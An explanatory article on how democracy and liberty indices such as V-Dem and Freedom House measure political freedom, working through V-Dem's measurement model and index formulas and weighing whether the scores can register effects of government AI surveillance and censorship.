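# Using democracy and liberty indices to track AI's effects on political freedom

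## What do these indices measure, and why use them to follow AI?

Democracy and liberty indices are scores, mostly yearly, of how democratic or free countries are. Universities, advocacy organisations and private research firms produce them, largely by asking specialists to judge things such as the conduct of elections, the freedom of the press and the independence of the courts. Political scientists use the scores to study why democracies fail, and governments, aid agencies and newspapers use them to compare countries. Many governments now use artificial intelligence (AI) to watch, censor and punish people. It is hard to tell whether the scores could show the political effects of these uses of AI.

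An indicator is the score on one question, such as how much a government monitors social media. An index combines several indicators into a single number using a fixed rule.

### Judging and counting

Most indicators in this field come from expert coding, in which a specialist on a country answers a question by choosing among described categories and the project converts the choice into a number. *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (Baron, Blair and colleagues, 2024) gives typical examples. Whether there is media bias against opposition parties and whether the government attempts to repress civil society organisations are both questions that can't be answered by counting.

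Other researchers prefer to use facts anyone can check, such as whether the incumbent won re-election, whether a term limit still stands, or how many journalists were jailed that year. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng built an index from such facts. Others log events. By mid-2024 the Democratic Erosion Consortium, to which Baron and colleagues belong, had recorded 5,979 events in 143 countries, from court-packing to protests in defence of democracy.

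Each of these methods has drawbacks. A project can ask experts about anything, including voter intimidation and self-censorship, which leave little trace in official records. But experts may absorb the media's account of a country, and outsiders cannot see how they weighed the facts. Counts avoid that problem but miss whatever is hard to count. Event logs show how a decline unfolded, but their totals can mislead because the consortium's data count a successful coup and a crackdown on a single protest as one event each.

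In Turkey, V-Dem's expert-based score and Little and Meng's index moved in parallel from 2000 until about 2012. The expert score then dropped steeply, while Little and Meng's index stayed roughly level until 2020. The event log for those years has many entries on the violent suppression of the 2013 protests, and on the state of emergency and mass arrests that followed the failed coup of 2016. Little and Meng's index hardly moved because it is built on facts such as whether a term limit was lifted or an opposition party banned, and these events did neither. Baron and colleagues conclude that it probably understated the decline. Similarly, an AI camera network that frightens people away from a demonstration doesn't change the electoral rules. If any yearly country score registers that effect, it is more likely to be an expert-coded one, though researchers still dispute how much of the worldwide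 decline in such scores is real.

### The main indices

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based in Gothenburg, Sweden, publishes the largest dataset on democracy every March. According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the dataset has over 32 million data points on 202 countries and territories from 1789 to 2025, with more than 4,200 scholars and other experts involved. V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections and the freedoms they need, such as free expression and association. The Liberal Democracy Index, on the same scale, adds civil liberties, the rule of law, and courts and legislatures that can check the executive. A statistical model combines the experts' answers and gives each estimate an uncertainty range.

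Freedom House, a US non-profit organisation, publishes two ratings. The latest edition of the broader one, *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), covers 195 countries and 13 territories. Analysts and country experts award 0 to 4 points on each of 25 indicators of political rights and civil liberties, for a total of up to 100. Freedom House also labels each country Free, Partly Free or Not Free.

The other rating, Freedom on the Net, is based on 21 questions about the internet alone. It covers censorship, online surveillance and arrests for social media posts, so it is the most relevant to the uses of AI discussed here. Its weakness is its limited country coverage, which shrank in 2026. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025) assessed 72 countries. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the main essay of the 2026 edition, covers only 38, because Freedom House paused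 work on 34 others.

The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research firm, scores 167 countries and territories from 0 to 10 in its Democracy Index. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation in Stockholm, publishes a set of indices that go back to 1975. The 2025 edition covered 173 countries, according to Democracy Without Borders.

All these projects try to detect, among other things, democratic backsliding, which is a decline in the democratic quality of a country's institutions, usually led by those in power. It tends to happen in small steps and, unlike a coup, has no single date. V-Dem uses "backsliding" only for countries that start out as democracies. It uses "autocratization" for any substantial move away from democracy, including in countries that are already autocracies. The broader term is more useful for tracking AI's effects, since several of the best-documented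 cases involving AI come from China and Russia.

### How AI could affect political freedom

AI could reduce political freedom by three main routes: surveillance, control of information, and targeted punishment.

Surveillance has gone furthest in Xinjiang, in western China, where the regional police developed the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It pools data from many sources to monitor residents and pick out supposed security threats. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) summarises a study of this platform and five other systems by the policy researchers Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) describes how monitoring of the region's Uyghur population combines biometric data, phone tracking and AI-driven risk scores. Much of that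 equipment is older than recent AI. In this account, AI adds speed and scale, and automates decisions that people used to make.

DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, is a clear example of how AI can be used to control information. Bernard notes that it follows Beijing's communications policy on Taiwan and the 1989 events at Tiananmen Square. Users of such a model can encounter censorship even when nobody has blocked a page or deleted a post. China's AI content filters censor in a more familiar way, by removing social media posts as they appear.

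The documented case of targeted punishment is Sfera, a face recognition system in the Moscow Metro. Sania and her co-authors class it as a payment system, but police have used it to identify people who took part in earlier anti-government protests and to arrest them before planned actions. This is also surveillance, but it differs in leading to arrest and in its timing. When police arrest people before a protest, there may be no crowd for a journalist to photograph or a researcher to count.

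Democracies use such systems too. The same study covers face recognition vans used by 13 British police forces and a licence-plate camera network from a private American company. A government can also cite AI as a reason to restrict speech without using AI itself. The Mexican state of San Luis Potosí made it a crime to intentionally spread AI-generated disinformation. In May 2026, Vesteinsson reports, authorities there used the law to detain two online journalists, apparently because they had reported on a video that accused the governor of corruption. The governor said the video was AI-generated. A rating of online freedom might well fall after an episode like that, but whether to count the fall as an effect of AI would be debatable.

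AI can also help citizens and opposition movements. A small party or a banned newspaper can use it to translate, to draft, or to search through documents it has no staff to read. Carrozza and colleagues argue that AI has changed the conditions for both control and resistance, and note that recorded incidents of dissent in China have kept rising while digital surveillance has deepened. This is good evidence that control is incomplete, but weaker evidence that AI helped anyone protest, since they name no AI tool that protesters used and grant that surveillance may be suppressing dissent that would otherwise have occurred. An index would capture only the net effect of AI on control and resistance.

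### From deployment to score

The indices include expert ratings of press censorship and the conduct of elections that cover years long before police began using face recognition, so researchers can compare conditions before and after. Because the larger indices cover nearly every country, researchers can also compare governments that bought a lot of AI surveillance with those that bought little. Anyone can download V-Dem's data, and Freedom House supplies the Freedom on the Net scores on request.

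A score can reveal an effect of AI only if several steps all occur. A government must use AI in a way that changes political life. Experts on the country must notice the change and adjust their answers, and those answers must change the published score. Finally, an analyst must trace the change in the score back to AI.

The Moscow arrests would lower Russia's score only if several things happened. They would first have to deter enough people to affect Russian politics. Experts would then have to find out, although people who decide to stay at home don't make the news. The experts would also have to think the effect serious enough to cross their threshold for choosing a lower answer category, and an expert who already gave the lowest answer can't go lower. Freedom House kept Russia at 12 points out of 100 and China at 9 for 2025, although it reported that both governments took further steps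 to suppress dissent that year. Had Russia's score dropped, someone would still have had to separate the effect of the cameras from the effects of the war in Ukraine and the growing number of prosecutions for antiwar speech.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a government has deployed AI in a way that harms political freedom, and each of the five later steps has an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. About two in three harmful deployments would therefore go undetected, even though each step is fairly reliable.

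Errors can also occur in the other direction. Experts who have read a lot about AI surveillance may lower a country's score before anything in its politics has changed. Baron and colleagues raise a more general version of this concern about media narratives.

AI surveillance is probably most likely to affect the scores of countries in the middle of the scale, which still have room to fall. Carrozza and colleagues think AI matters most for governments that never had China's dense network of neighbourhood committees and local police, and that can now buy important parts of a surveillance system ready-made. They mention Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia among the countries whose governments are interested. But scores in the middle of the scale also change for other reasons. Sri Lanka gained 5 points in Freedom in the World for 2025, as a new government worked against corruption and promoted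 religious tolerance. Any harm from surveillance in such a year would only make the gain slightly smaller, and the score alone would not reveal it.

### Where the scores stand

Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Because some countries lie close to the dividing line, the number of autocracies could be anywhere from 84 to 105, and the number of democracies from 74 to 95. They find 44 countries autocratizing and 18 democratizing. They count a country as autocratizing when its score on the Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, falls by a total of more than 0.1 within several years.

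Freedom of expression is the most affected aspect of democracy in V-Dem's data. Between 2015 and 2025 it worsened in 44 countries and improved in 11. (These 44 are not necessarily the same countries as the 44 that are autocratizing.) Government censorship of the media is first on the list of declining indicators.

Freedom House reports a similar trend. In *Freedom in the World 2026*, scores fell in 54 countries during 2025 and rose in 35, the 20th consecutive year in which declines outnumbered gains. Over those two decades, the global average score for personal expression fell by 17%, and those for media freedom and due process fell by 15% each, according to Freedom House's *After 20 Years of Global Decline, These Basic Freedoms Have Been Hit Hardest*. Its press release, *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026), says that 21% of the world's people live in countries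 rated Free, down from 46% two decades ago. Much of that drop came when Freedom House downgraded India, which has more than a sixth of the world's people, to Partly Free in its ratings for 2020.

The indices do not all agree about the latest year. EIU (2026) says democracy scores stabilised in 2025 after eight years of decline, although its global average rose by only 0.02 points on the ten-point scale, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Democracy stabilizes globally after eight years of decline, EIU says*. International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy 2026* (2026) documents overall stagnation, with declines in areas including elections, free expression and access to justice.

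None of these figures shows what caused a change. Freedom House says that no single cause can explain the long decline, and names four factors behind the largest losses: armed conflict, coups, the erosion of democratic institutions, and repression by autocrats. AI is not on the list, but we can infer little from its absence, because camera networks and automated censorship would count as repression. Some of the largest declines clearly had other causes. Guinea-Bissau lost more points than any other country in 2025, after armed men stormed the election commission's office and destroyed ballots. In the United States, whose score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell by 24% within a year, Nord and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to a rapid concentration of power in the presidency.

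The timing also suggests that AI did not start the trend. Freedom House's run of yearly declines began in 2006, and in V-Dem's data autocratizing countries have outnumbered democratizing ones since 2012, before governments widely used today's kinds of face recognition or automated content filters. AI may still have steepened the decline or helped prolong it, but a worldwide count of rising and falling countries cannot show whether it did.

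## How does V-Dem turn experts' answers into a score?

Most of V-Dem's experts answer questions about a single country. V-Dem turns their answers into indicators using a statistical model called the measurement model. It then combines the indicators into components, such as freedom of expression, and the components into an index. Any of these stages can make a real political change look smaller than it is.

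### The experts and their answers

V-Dem tries to find at least five experts for every question in every country, and *Methodology* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 5.1 for the latest round. The questions are grouped into questionnaires by subject, such as elections, the courts, the media and digital society. Few experts know enough to answer more than two to four questionnaires, so V-Dem has used about 38 experts per country over the life of the project.

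At least three of the five experts should be nationals or permanent residents of the country, to guard against a Western or northern bias. V-Dem makes exceptions where it can't find qualified locals who are independent of the government, or where taking part could endanger them. Both problems are more likely under repressive governments, so the panels for some of the countries with the best-documented AI surveillance may depend more on people who live abroad. Three quarters of all the experts have a doctorate and roughly 70% work at a university. V-Dem rejects candidates with close ties to a political party or to senior officials. It keeps the experts' names secret and pays each expert a small fee.

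Each expert works alone, through an online form. One question is whether there is freedom from political killings, meaning killings by the state or its agents without due process to get rid of opponents. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the five answer categories. An expert chooses 0 if such killings are systematic and top leaders typically approve of them, 1 if they are frequent and top leaders do little to stop them, 2 if they are occasional and usually lack the leaders' approval, 3 if there are a few isolated cases, and 4 if there are none.

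Experts also rate their confidence in each answer, up to 100. If they know the exact date of a change during the year, they can enter it, and V-Dem then averages the year's scores, weighted by the number of days each one applied. A crackdown that starts on 1 December therefore has about 8% of its full effect on that year's score.

### Putting the experts on one scale

Two experts who know the same facts may still choose different answer categories because one has a stricter idea of what "occasional" or "isolated" means. Each expert has their own thresholds, the points at which they move from one category to the next. These differences are fairly easy to detect within one country, since several experts rate the same years and a strict one keeps choosing lower categories than the rest. They are much harder to detect between countries, because if all the experts on one country are strict and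 all the experts on another are lenient, no one can tell from their answers alone.

V-Dem has two main ways of connecting the panels. First, it asks some experts to code a second country for the same questions and years. Coppedge and colleagues give the number of these experts as 600 in one passage and 700 in another, out of more than 5,000. Second, about 350 other experts rated several countries for a single date, usually 1 January 2012. V-Dem now uses these one-off ratings only to estimate the experts' thresholds, because including them in the countries' scores produced artificial jumps in the year they covered.

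The other method is the anchoring vignette, a short description of an imaginary country. It contains everything an expert needs to answer the question, so experts on Chad and experts on Norway can rate the same case. V-Dem tries to write each vignette close to the boundary between two categories, where strict and lenient experts are most likely to disagree. Experts can decline to rate vignettes, and those who agree usually get them for about a fifth of the questions they have answered. In recent rounds the response rate among returning experts has often approached 80%.

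Pemstein and colleagues say that these links do not fully solve the problem and that errors in comparisons between countries remain possible. Research on AI can therefore rely more safely on a change within one country than on a difference in level between two countries. Researchers can also use the links to detect an expert who is stricter than others, but not a standard that has tightened everywhere at once.

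### The measurement model

The model starts from a simple account of how an expert arrives at an answer:

ỹ = z + e

Here z is the true level of, say, freedom from political killings in one country and year, on a continuous scale where 0 is roughly the average of all countries and years. ỹ is the level one expert perceives, and e is that expert's error. The errors average zero, and their typical size is σ, which is small for a reliable expert.

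The expert then reports category k if the perceived level lies between two of their own thresholds:

τₖ₋₁ < ỹ ≤ τₖ

Each τ is a threshold, and every expert has a separate set of them. The lowest category has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit. Together these two statements give the probability that an expert chooses category k:

P(k) = F((τₖ − z)/σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − z)/σ)

F is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. Suppose a category is one unit wide and the true level is in its middle. An expert with a σ of 0.5 chooses the right category 68% of the time, compared with 38% for a σ of 1 and 20% for a σ of 2. Even good experts will often disagree by a category, which is why V-Dem wants five of them.

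V-Dem has only the experts' answers, so its software searches for the true levels, thresholds and error sizes (σ) that would together make those answers likely. It assigns higher thresholds to an expert who consistently gives lower answers than others for the same years and vignettes, and a large σ to one whose answers rise and fall with little relation to everyone else's.

With so few links between countries, V-Dem has to supplement the experts' answers with assumptions. It assumes that an expert's thresholds lie fairly near the average for experts on the same country, and that the country average lies fairly near the world average. A parameter controls how near, and Pemstein and colleagues set it to 0.2 at both levels after much experimenting, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. As a result, V-Dem only partly corrects for an expert's extreme standards unless the evidence is strong.

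V-Dem also gives each true level a starting value, which is the average of the experts' answers, weighted by their confidence ratings and rescaled to fit the model. The model estimates each expert's reliability from the pattern of answers, not from the confidence ratings, so an expert can't gain lasting influence simply by reporting high confidence in every answer.

### Five invented experts

Suppose five experts rate political killings in an invented country, all with the same confidence. A typical expert's thresholds are at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Ana, Bo and Carla have typical thresholds and are reliable, and each answers 3. Dev is just as reliable but stricter, with every threshold half a unit higher, and answers 2. Emil has typical thresholds but makes large errors, and answers 0.

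| Expert | Answer | Perceived level | Typical error (σ) | Weight (1/σ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bo | 3 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Carla | 3 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dev | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Emil | 0 | −2.0 | 2 | 0.25 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, the table uses the middle of the category each expert chose as the perceived level. Dev's 2 covers 0 to 1, so its middle is 0.5. A 2 from Ana would cover −0.5 to 0.5, so its middle would be 0. Emil's 0 has no lower limit and therefore no middle, so the table uses −2 for convenience.

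The plain average of the five answers is 2.2. If the average over all countries and years is 2, with a standard deviation of 1, the starting value is 0.2. It has a weight of 1. The estimate is the weighted average of the starting value and the five perceived levels:

(0.2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 − 0.5) / (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.25) = 3.2 / 5.25 = 0.61

(The −0.5 is Emil's −2 times a weight of 0.25. Pemstein and colleagues print the weights as 1/σ in their summary formula, but the square follows from their own definitions.)

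Treating all five experts as typical and equally reliable would have given an estimate of 0.20. Interpreting Dev's answer using Dev's own thresholds raises it to 0.28. Giving less weight to Emil, who is unreliable, makes a larger difference, raising it to 0.61. A typical expert would put a country at 0.20 in category 2 (occasional killings) and one at 0.61 in category 3 (isolated killings).

That discount may also fall on experts who are right, because someone who regularly notices things that others miss may produce much the same pattern of answers as someone who makes mistakes. If only one member of a panel understands what a new surveillance system can do, that person's lower rating is only one of five, and repeated disagreement may reduce its weight further. V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026) offers a public file with experts' individual ratings and reliability scores for 273 indicators.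 An analyst could search it for early dissenters whose view the rest of the panel later came to share.

V-Dem strongly presumes that its experts are right and rarely overrules them. It automatically checks for answers that fit neither the expert's earlier ratings nor the rest of the panel's, and looks closely at the most extreme cases, such as sudden jumps across many questions in the latest years. Coppedge and colleagues report that V-Dem has removed the ratings of fewer than a dozen people in ten years. It would almost certainly keep the ratings of an expert who marked a country down because of news stories about AI.

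### Uncertainty ranges, and what happens when experts leave

V-Dem publishes a range with each estimate, chosen so that the true level has a 68% chance of lying inside it. The range widens when experts are few or when they disagree in ways that thresholds and known unreliability can't explain. In the invented example, it runs from 0.17 to 1.05. V-Dem's real calculation would usually give a wider range, because experts report only the category their perception falls into, not its exact level.

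Pemstein and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that it is reasonable to believe something changed if the ranges for two years do not overlap. This is a demanding test for a single indicator. If Ana alone moves from 3 to 2 the following year, the estimate falls from 0.61 to 0.38, which is well inside the earlier range. All four of the reliable experts would have to move down a category for the two ranges to separate. An analyst can do better by using the 1,800 simulated values that V-Dem publishes for each score to calculate the probability that the level fell and by how much. Indices that combine several indicators are also steadier than any one indicator.

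A score can change when experts leave, even if nothing in the country has changed. If Bo and Carla drop out and the others repeat their answers, the estimate falls from 0.61 to 0.21, which moves the country from category 3 to category 2. Each remaining expert also has more influence on the estimate. If Ana changed her answer from 3 to 2, the estimate would now fall by 0.41, compared with 0.23 when there were five experts.

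Pemstein and colleagues found something similar in real data from the Netherlands. An early version of the model used the world average as every country's starting value. That version showed political killings in the Netherlands getting worse in 2013 and 2014, even though this was the only period in which all the experts agreed that there were none. Several experts had left, and with fewer answers, the estimate moved towards the world average. Starting from the experts' own average removed the false decline, but the range for those years is still wider.

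In *Codebook*, Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2025) strongly advise against using any estimate based on three or fewer experts. They suspect that large jumps in such estimates mostly reflect which experts chose to leave. V-Dem publishes the number of experts behind every score so that users can filter these estimates out. A study of AI's effects should do this first, because V-Dem was replacing many of its original experts during the years when governments adopted AI surveillance.

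Another difficulty is that new experts may set their thresholds differently if they have only recent decades in mind. V-Dem's first panels mostly coded everything from 1900 to 2012, whereas newcomers cover only the period since 2005. V-Dem now asks newcomers to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 as well, and their answers for recent years have since come closer to those of the original experts.

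V-Dem does not smooth scores from year to year, so a sudden deterioration can appear at full size. When it experimented with smoothing, Germany's good post-war record raised the estimates for political killings during the Holocaust, even though every expert had chosen the lowest category for that period. V-Dem also treats any stretch of time in which no expert changes their answer as a single observation, because experts tend to judge whole periods at once. The online form lets them drag one answer across many years. As a result, if AI makes censorship a little more thorough each year, the indicator stays flat until at least one expert changes their answer.

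### From indicators to the two main indices

The Electoral Democracy Index has five components: elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association, suffrage and freedom of expression. V-Dem (2026) lists eight indicators under freedom of expression. They cover government censorship of the media, harassment of journalists, media bias, media self-censorship, how critical the press and broadcasters are, the range of views they carry, people's freedom to discuss politics, and academic and cultural freedom.

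V-Dem's survey includes a section on online censorship, monitoring, shutdowns and disinformation, called the Digital Society Survey, but neither the Electoral nor the Liberal Democracy Index uses any of its questions. V-Dem uses a separate question on internet censorship in an index of government accountability, but not in these two. AI surveillance can lower either democracy score only if it changes experts' answers to more general questions, such as how freely people talk about politics.

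V-Dem combines the eight expression indicators using factor analysis, a statistical method that estimates the variation several measures share. Roughly two thirds of the variation in media self-censorship is shared with the group, and the rest is specific to that indicator. If AI monitoring made journalists more cautious but didn't affect the other indicators, the combined expression score would reflect only part of the change.

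V-Dem then converts the result to a scale from 0 to 1, again with the cumulative normal distribution, which compresses both ends of the scale. A drop of half a unit on the underlying scale takes a country that starts at the average from 0.50 to 0.31, but one that starts two units below the average from 0.023 to 0.006. Deterioration in a very repressive country is therefore harder to see, even before V-Dem combines any components.

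For the Electoral Democracy Index, V-Dem takes the average of a product and a weighted sum:

Electoral index = ½ × (O × C × A × S × E) + ½ × (O/8 + C/4 + A/4 + S/8 + E/4)

O stands for elected officials, C for clean elections, A for association, S for suffrage and E for expression. The product reflects the idea that every part of democracy is necessary, since the right to vote is worth little if the count is fraudulent. The sum lets a strength in one part make up for a weakness in another. Coppedge and colleagues give the example of Switzerland before 1971, where women could not vote in national elections but, unlike Italians under Mussolini, could still organise, protest and read independent media. V-Dem found no strong reason to prefer either idea, so it gave the product and the sum equal weight. In the sum, elected officials and suffrage each count half as much as each of the other parts,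 because a country can score well on them through formal rules alone.

The Liberal Democracy Index adds a liberal component, which is the average of three measures: equality before the law and individual liberty, the courts' power over the executive, and the legislature's power over the executive. The formula is

Liberal index = 0.25 × P^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × P^1.585 × L

where P is the electoral index and L the liberal component. V-Dem chose the odd-looking exponent to fit one case. A country halfway up the electoral index, with a perfect liberal component, should get exactly 0.5. Putting P = 0.5 and L = 1 into the formula means that 0.5 raised to the exponent must equal one third, which makes the exponent about 1.585. It reduces low electoral scores by proportionally more than high ones, so liberal institutions count for less where elections are weak.

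### The same loss in a democracy and an autocracy

Suppose that new censorship lowers the freedom of expression score by 0.1 in two countries, a democracy and an autocracy, and changes nothing else. The component scores here are invented, but the results follow from V-Dem's formulas.

| | Democracy | Autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Elected officials | 1 | 0 |
| Suffrage | 1 | 1 |
| Clean elections | 0.8 | 0.1 |
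| Association | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Liberal component | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Expression, before and after | 0.8 → 0.7 | 0.2 → 0.1 |
| Electoral index | 0.681 → 0.637 | 0.1125 → 0.1000 |
| Liberal index | 0.554 → 0.518 | 0.0344 → 0.0328 |

In the democracy, the product falls from 0.512 to 0.448 and the weighted sum from 0.850 to 0.825. The electoral index, which is the average of the two, drops by about 0.045. In the autocracy, the product stays at zero because the country has no elected officials. The sum falls from 0.225 to 0.200, so the index drops by 0.0125.

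The gap is much larger in the liberal index. The same loss of expression lowers the democracy's score by about 0.036 and the autocracy's by less than 0.002, a more than twentyfold difference. The exponent shrinks the autocracy's already small electoral score, and the autocracy's weak liberal component then limits how much the remaining electoral score affects the index.

The comparison gives the autocracy an elected-officials score of zero, although many autocracies do hold elections for their highest offices. A score of 1 would make almost no difference. The falls in the comparison would then be 0.013 for the autocracy's electoral index and about 0.002 for its liberal index, because clean elections and association are so low that the product stays close to zero. If anything, the comparison overstates how much the autocracy's indices respond to a given deterioration. The scale is compressed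 at its ends, so a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 takes a deterioration about 40% larger, on the underlying scale, than a fall from 0.8 to 0.7.

Coppedge and colleagues tested other ways of combining the five electoral components, including a pure product and a pure sum, and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 with the official index. These correlations suggest that the choice of formula has little effect on how countries rank, but it can still affect the size of a change within one country. A pure sum would lower both invented countries' scores by 0.025, while a pure product would lower the democracy's score by 0.064 and leave the autocracy's unchanged.

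The headline indices therefore move least where rule is harshest, including in several of the countries whose governments have gone furthest in using AI. The invented democracy would pass V-Dem's threshold for autocratization, a drop of 0.1 in the index, if expression fell from 0.8 to a little under 0.58. In the autocracy, expression could fall to zero and the index would fall by only 0.025. To track AI's effects in a country like that, an analyst has to look at the expression component or, better, the individual indicators behind it.

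## How does Freedom House score countries and the internet?

Freedom House reaches its scores by discussion. Analysts propose scores, and other people review them until everyone agrees on one number. V-Dem's experts instead work alone, and a statistical model reconciles their answers. Freedom House used discussion for both of its ratings until budget cuts changed how it produces Freedom on the Net.

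### Freedom in the World

Outside analysts do the first round of work. Global Democracy Coalition's *Freedom in the World Report 2026* (2026) lists their sources as on-the-ground research, local contacts, news articles, and information from governments and non-governmental organisations. Expert advisers and regional specialists then vet the analysts' conclusions. The final scores represent a consensus of the analysts, advisers and Freedom House staff. Each edition covers one calendar year, and the 2026 edition covers 2025.

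Ten of the 25 indicators concern political rights, such as fair elections, and are worth up to 40 points. The other fifteen concern civil liberties, such as free expression and due process, and are worth up to 60. Freedom House gives the two groups equal weight when it decides whether a country is Free, Partly Free or Not Free, so a point lost on political rights counts roughly 1.5 times as much as a point lost on civil liberties. Most of the harm AI surveillance could do would fall under civil liberties, where it takes more lost points to change a country's label.

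Discussion helps when a technology is new, because an analyst who understands what a surveillance system can do can explain it to the others and change the agreed score. Members of a V-Dem panel don't confer, so the same person's view might have little effect on the score.

However, a consensus score hides disagreement among reviewers. Freedom House publishes the same 2 out of 4 whether every reviewer initially chose 2 or half of them wanted a 3, and it gives no uncertainty range. A one-point fall could therefore reflect a clear deterioration or a close decision that went the other way this year. Outsiders also can't easily test whether reviewers were equally strict with different countries, whereas V-Dem's vignettes provide a partial check on this.

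Freedom House publishes a narrative report explaining its scores for every country and territory, and readers can compare the report with the score. V-Dem provides much less written justification. A researcher who sees one of its indicators fall can find out how many experts changed their answers, but not which events they had in mind. V-Dem's data are therefore better for judging whether a small change is real, and Freedom House's reports are better for finding out what may have caused it.

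### Freedom on the Net

Freedom House launched Freedom on the Net in 2011 with 37 countries, after a pilot in 2009. Each edition covers the twelve months from June to May. The *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology* divides the index's 21 questions into three categories.

| Category | Questions | Points | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles to access | 5 | 25 | Cost of connections, shutdowns, independence of regulators |
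| Limits on content | 8 | 35 | Blocked websites, forced deletions, self-censorship, manipulation |
| Violations of user rights | 8 | 40 | Arrests, surveillance, limits on anonymity, violence, hacking |

Each question is worth between 3 and 6 points. State surveillance of internet activity is worth 6, for instance, and cyberattacks are worth 3. More points mean more freedom. A country with 70 or more is Free, one with 40 to 69 is Partly Free, and one with less than 40 is Not Free. (Before the 2019 edition the scale ran the other way, so anyone who copies scores from old reports has to convert them.)

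Researchers use nearly 100 subquestions as reminders of what to consider, but don't score them individually. Two explicitly mention AI. One is whether the law requires generative AI systems to restrict content, and the other is whether the state uses AI for online surveillance without appropriate oversight.

The rating allows for legitimate restrictions if they are necessary, proportionate, transparent and open to appeal. It measures the freedom people have in practice, so it covers the conduct of technology companies as well as governments.

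Some of the points in a country's score depend on internet infrastructure and prices, which have little to do with repression. Freedom House's *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (2025), the main report of the 2025 edition, attributes improvements in Morocco, the Philippines and Uzbekistan to wider or more affordable internet service. A country's total could therefore rise in a year when its police began to monitor social media with AI, so researchers should look at the scores for individual questions as well as the total.

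### How events change a score

Iran had the largest decline in *Freedom on the Net 2026*. Its score fell from 13 in 2025 to 9, according to VPNLab.io (2026). Vesteinsson reports that in January 2026 the authorities killed thousands of people during nationwide protests, imprisoned around 50,000, and imposed a near-total internet shutdown for 20 days. In February, as the United States and Israel attacked the country, the authorities began another shutdown that cut off most of the population for about 88 days.

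Going by the wording of the checklist, these events bear on at least five questions.

| Event in Iran | Question it bears on | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdowns of 20 and 88 days | Does the government restrict connectivity? | 6 |
| Access to the global internet sold at five times the usual price | Is access too expensive for some people? | 3 |
| Prison for posts that criticised the authorities | Does the state penalise people for online activities? | 6 |
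| Buyers of that access had to consent to surveillance | Does state surveillance infringe on privacy? | 6 |
| Violent arrest and death of a man accused of having a Starlink satellite terminal | Do people face violence over online activities? | 5 |

The five questions are worth 26 points together, but Iran lost only four in total. It had 13 points across all 21 questions before these events, so it was probably already at or near zero on several of the five.

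Even so, no other country's score fell by more in the 2026 edition. If a war, a massacre and the longest national shutdown in the project's history lowered one country's score by four points, a new AI system will probably change a country's score by a point or two at most, and often not at all.

The United States lost three points in the 2025 edition, which Freedom House attributes to growing restrictions on civic space. The Trump administration detained several foreign nationals for one to two months over nonviolent online expression, and federal regulators threatened or carried out politicised investigations of media and technology companies. The harm in Iran was far greater, yet its score fell by only one point more. A point represents different amounts of harm in different countries, so a study that averages changes across countries will understate the harm in the most repressive ones.

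The US score stayed at 73 in the 2026 edition. Vesteinsson reports that federal authorities extensively monitored online activists in Minnesota, and that police in Tennessee jailed a man for 37 days over a Facebook meme. Neither event lowered the score, because it reflects how free the internet is in a given year, and the restrictions that had lowered it earlier were still in place. Likewise, a government that installs an AI monitoring system and runs it for ten years would lose points once, if at all. To find the effect, a researcher would need to know when the system started operating and look for a lasting drop from about that time.

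Labels can mislead readers about how much has changed. Georgia scored 70 in the 2025 edition, the lowest score that counts as Free, and became Partly Free in 2026. A one-point drop would have been enough to change its label. Iran's much more serious deterioration did not change its label because it was already Not Free.

### What the 2025 and 2026 editions say about AI

Freedom House reports that over the first 15 years of Freedom on the Net, scores fell the most, and most consistently, on the question of whether governments or other powerful actors manipulate online information. AI has played some part in this decline. Before Ghana's presidential election in December 2024, a network of automated accounts used ChatGPT to write posts supporting the ruling party. Fake news sites also use AI to produce many articles, which makes the sites look like established outlets.

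But the decline began long before such tools existed. In 2011, fake accounts attacked supporters of the protests in Bahrain. Malaysia's ruling coalition used a "cyber army" before the next general election, and in 2014 the Ethiopian government was secretly paying bloggers. Freedom House attributes the decline mainly to such covert campaigns and to pressure on online media to report what the government wants, and that pressure doesn't depend on AI.

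A better test of AI's contribution would be whether the decline sped up after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The 2025 report ranks the questions but does not give yearly figures for this question, so researchers would have to calculate them from the underlying scores. The question is also scored out of only 4 points, which limits how much faster scores could fall in countries that had already lost most of those points.

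Better AI could even lead researchers to raise a score by mistake. Angola's and Zimbabwe's scores rose slightly in the 2025 edition because government-linked manipulation appeared less common. It may well have been less common, but it would also have appeared so if AI-written posts had become harder to tell from those of ordinary users.

Much of the 2025 report's discussion of AI is about the future. The report warns that governments may build censorship into AI models developed under their control. There is already some evidence of this, as earlier Freedom House research found that rules in China and Vietnam required chatbots to follow the Communist Party line. In March 2025, Iran announced a national AI platform that, according to a scientist on the project, could work even if the country were completely cut off from the global internet. This could make a long shutdown less damaging for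 the government. The report also warns that AI investment in the Gulf monarchies may make surveillance more effective. These concerns are reasonable, but investments and announcements are not evidence that people have become less free.

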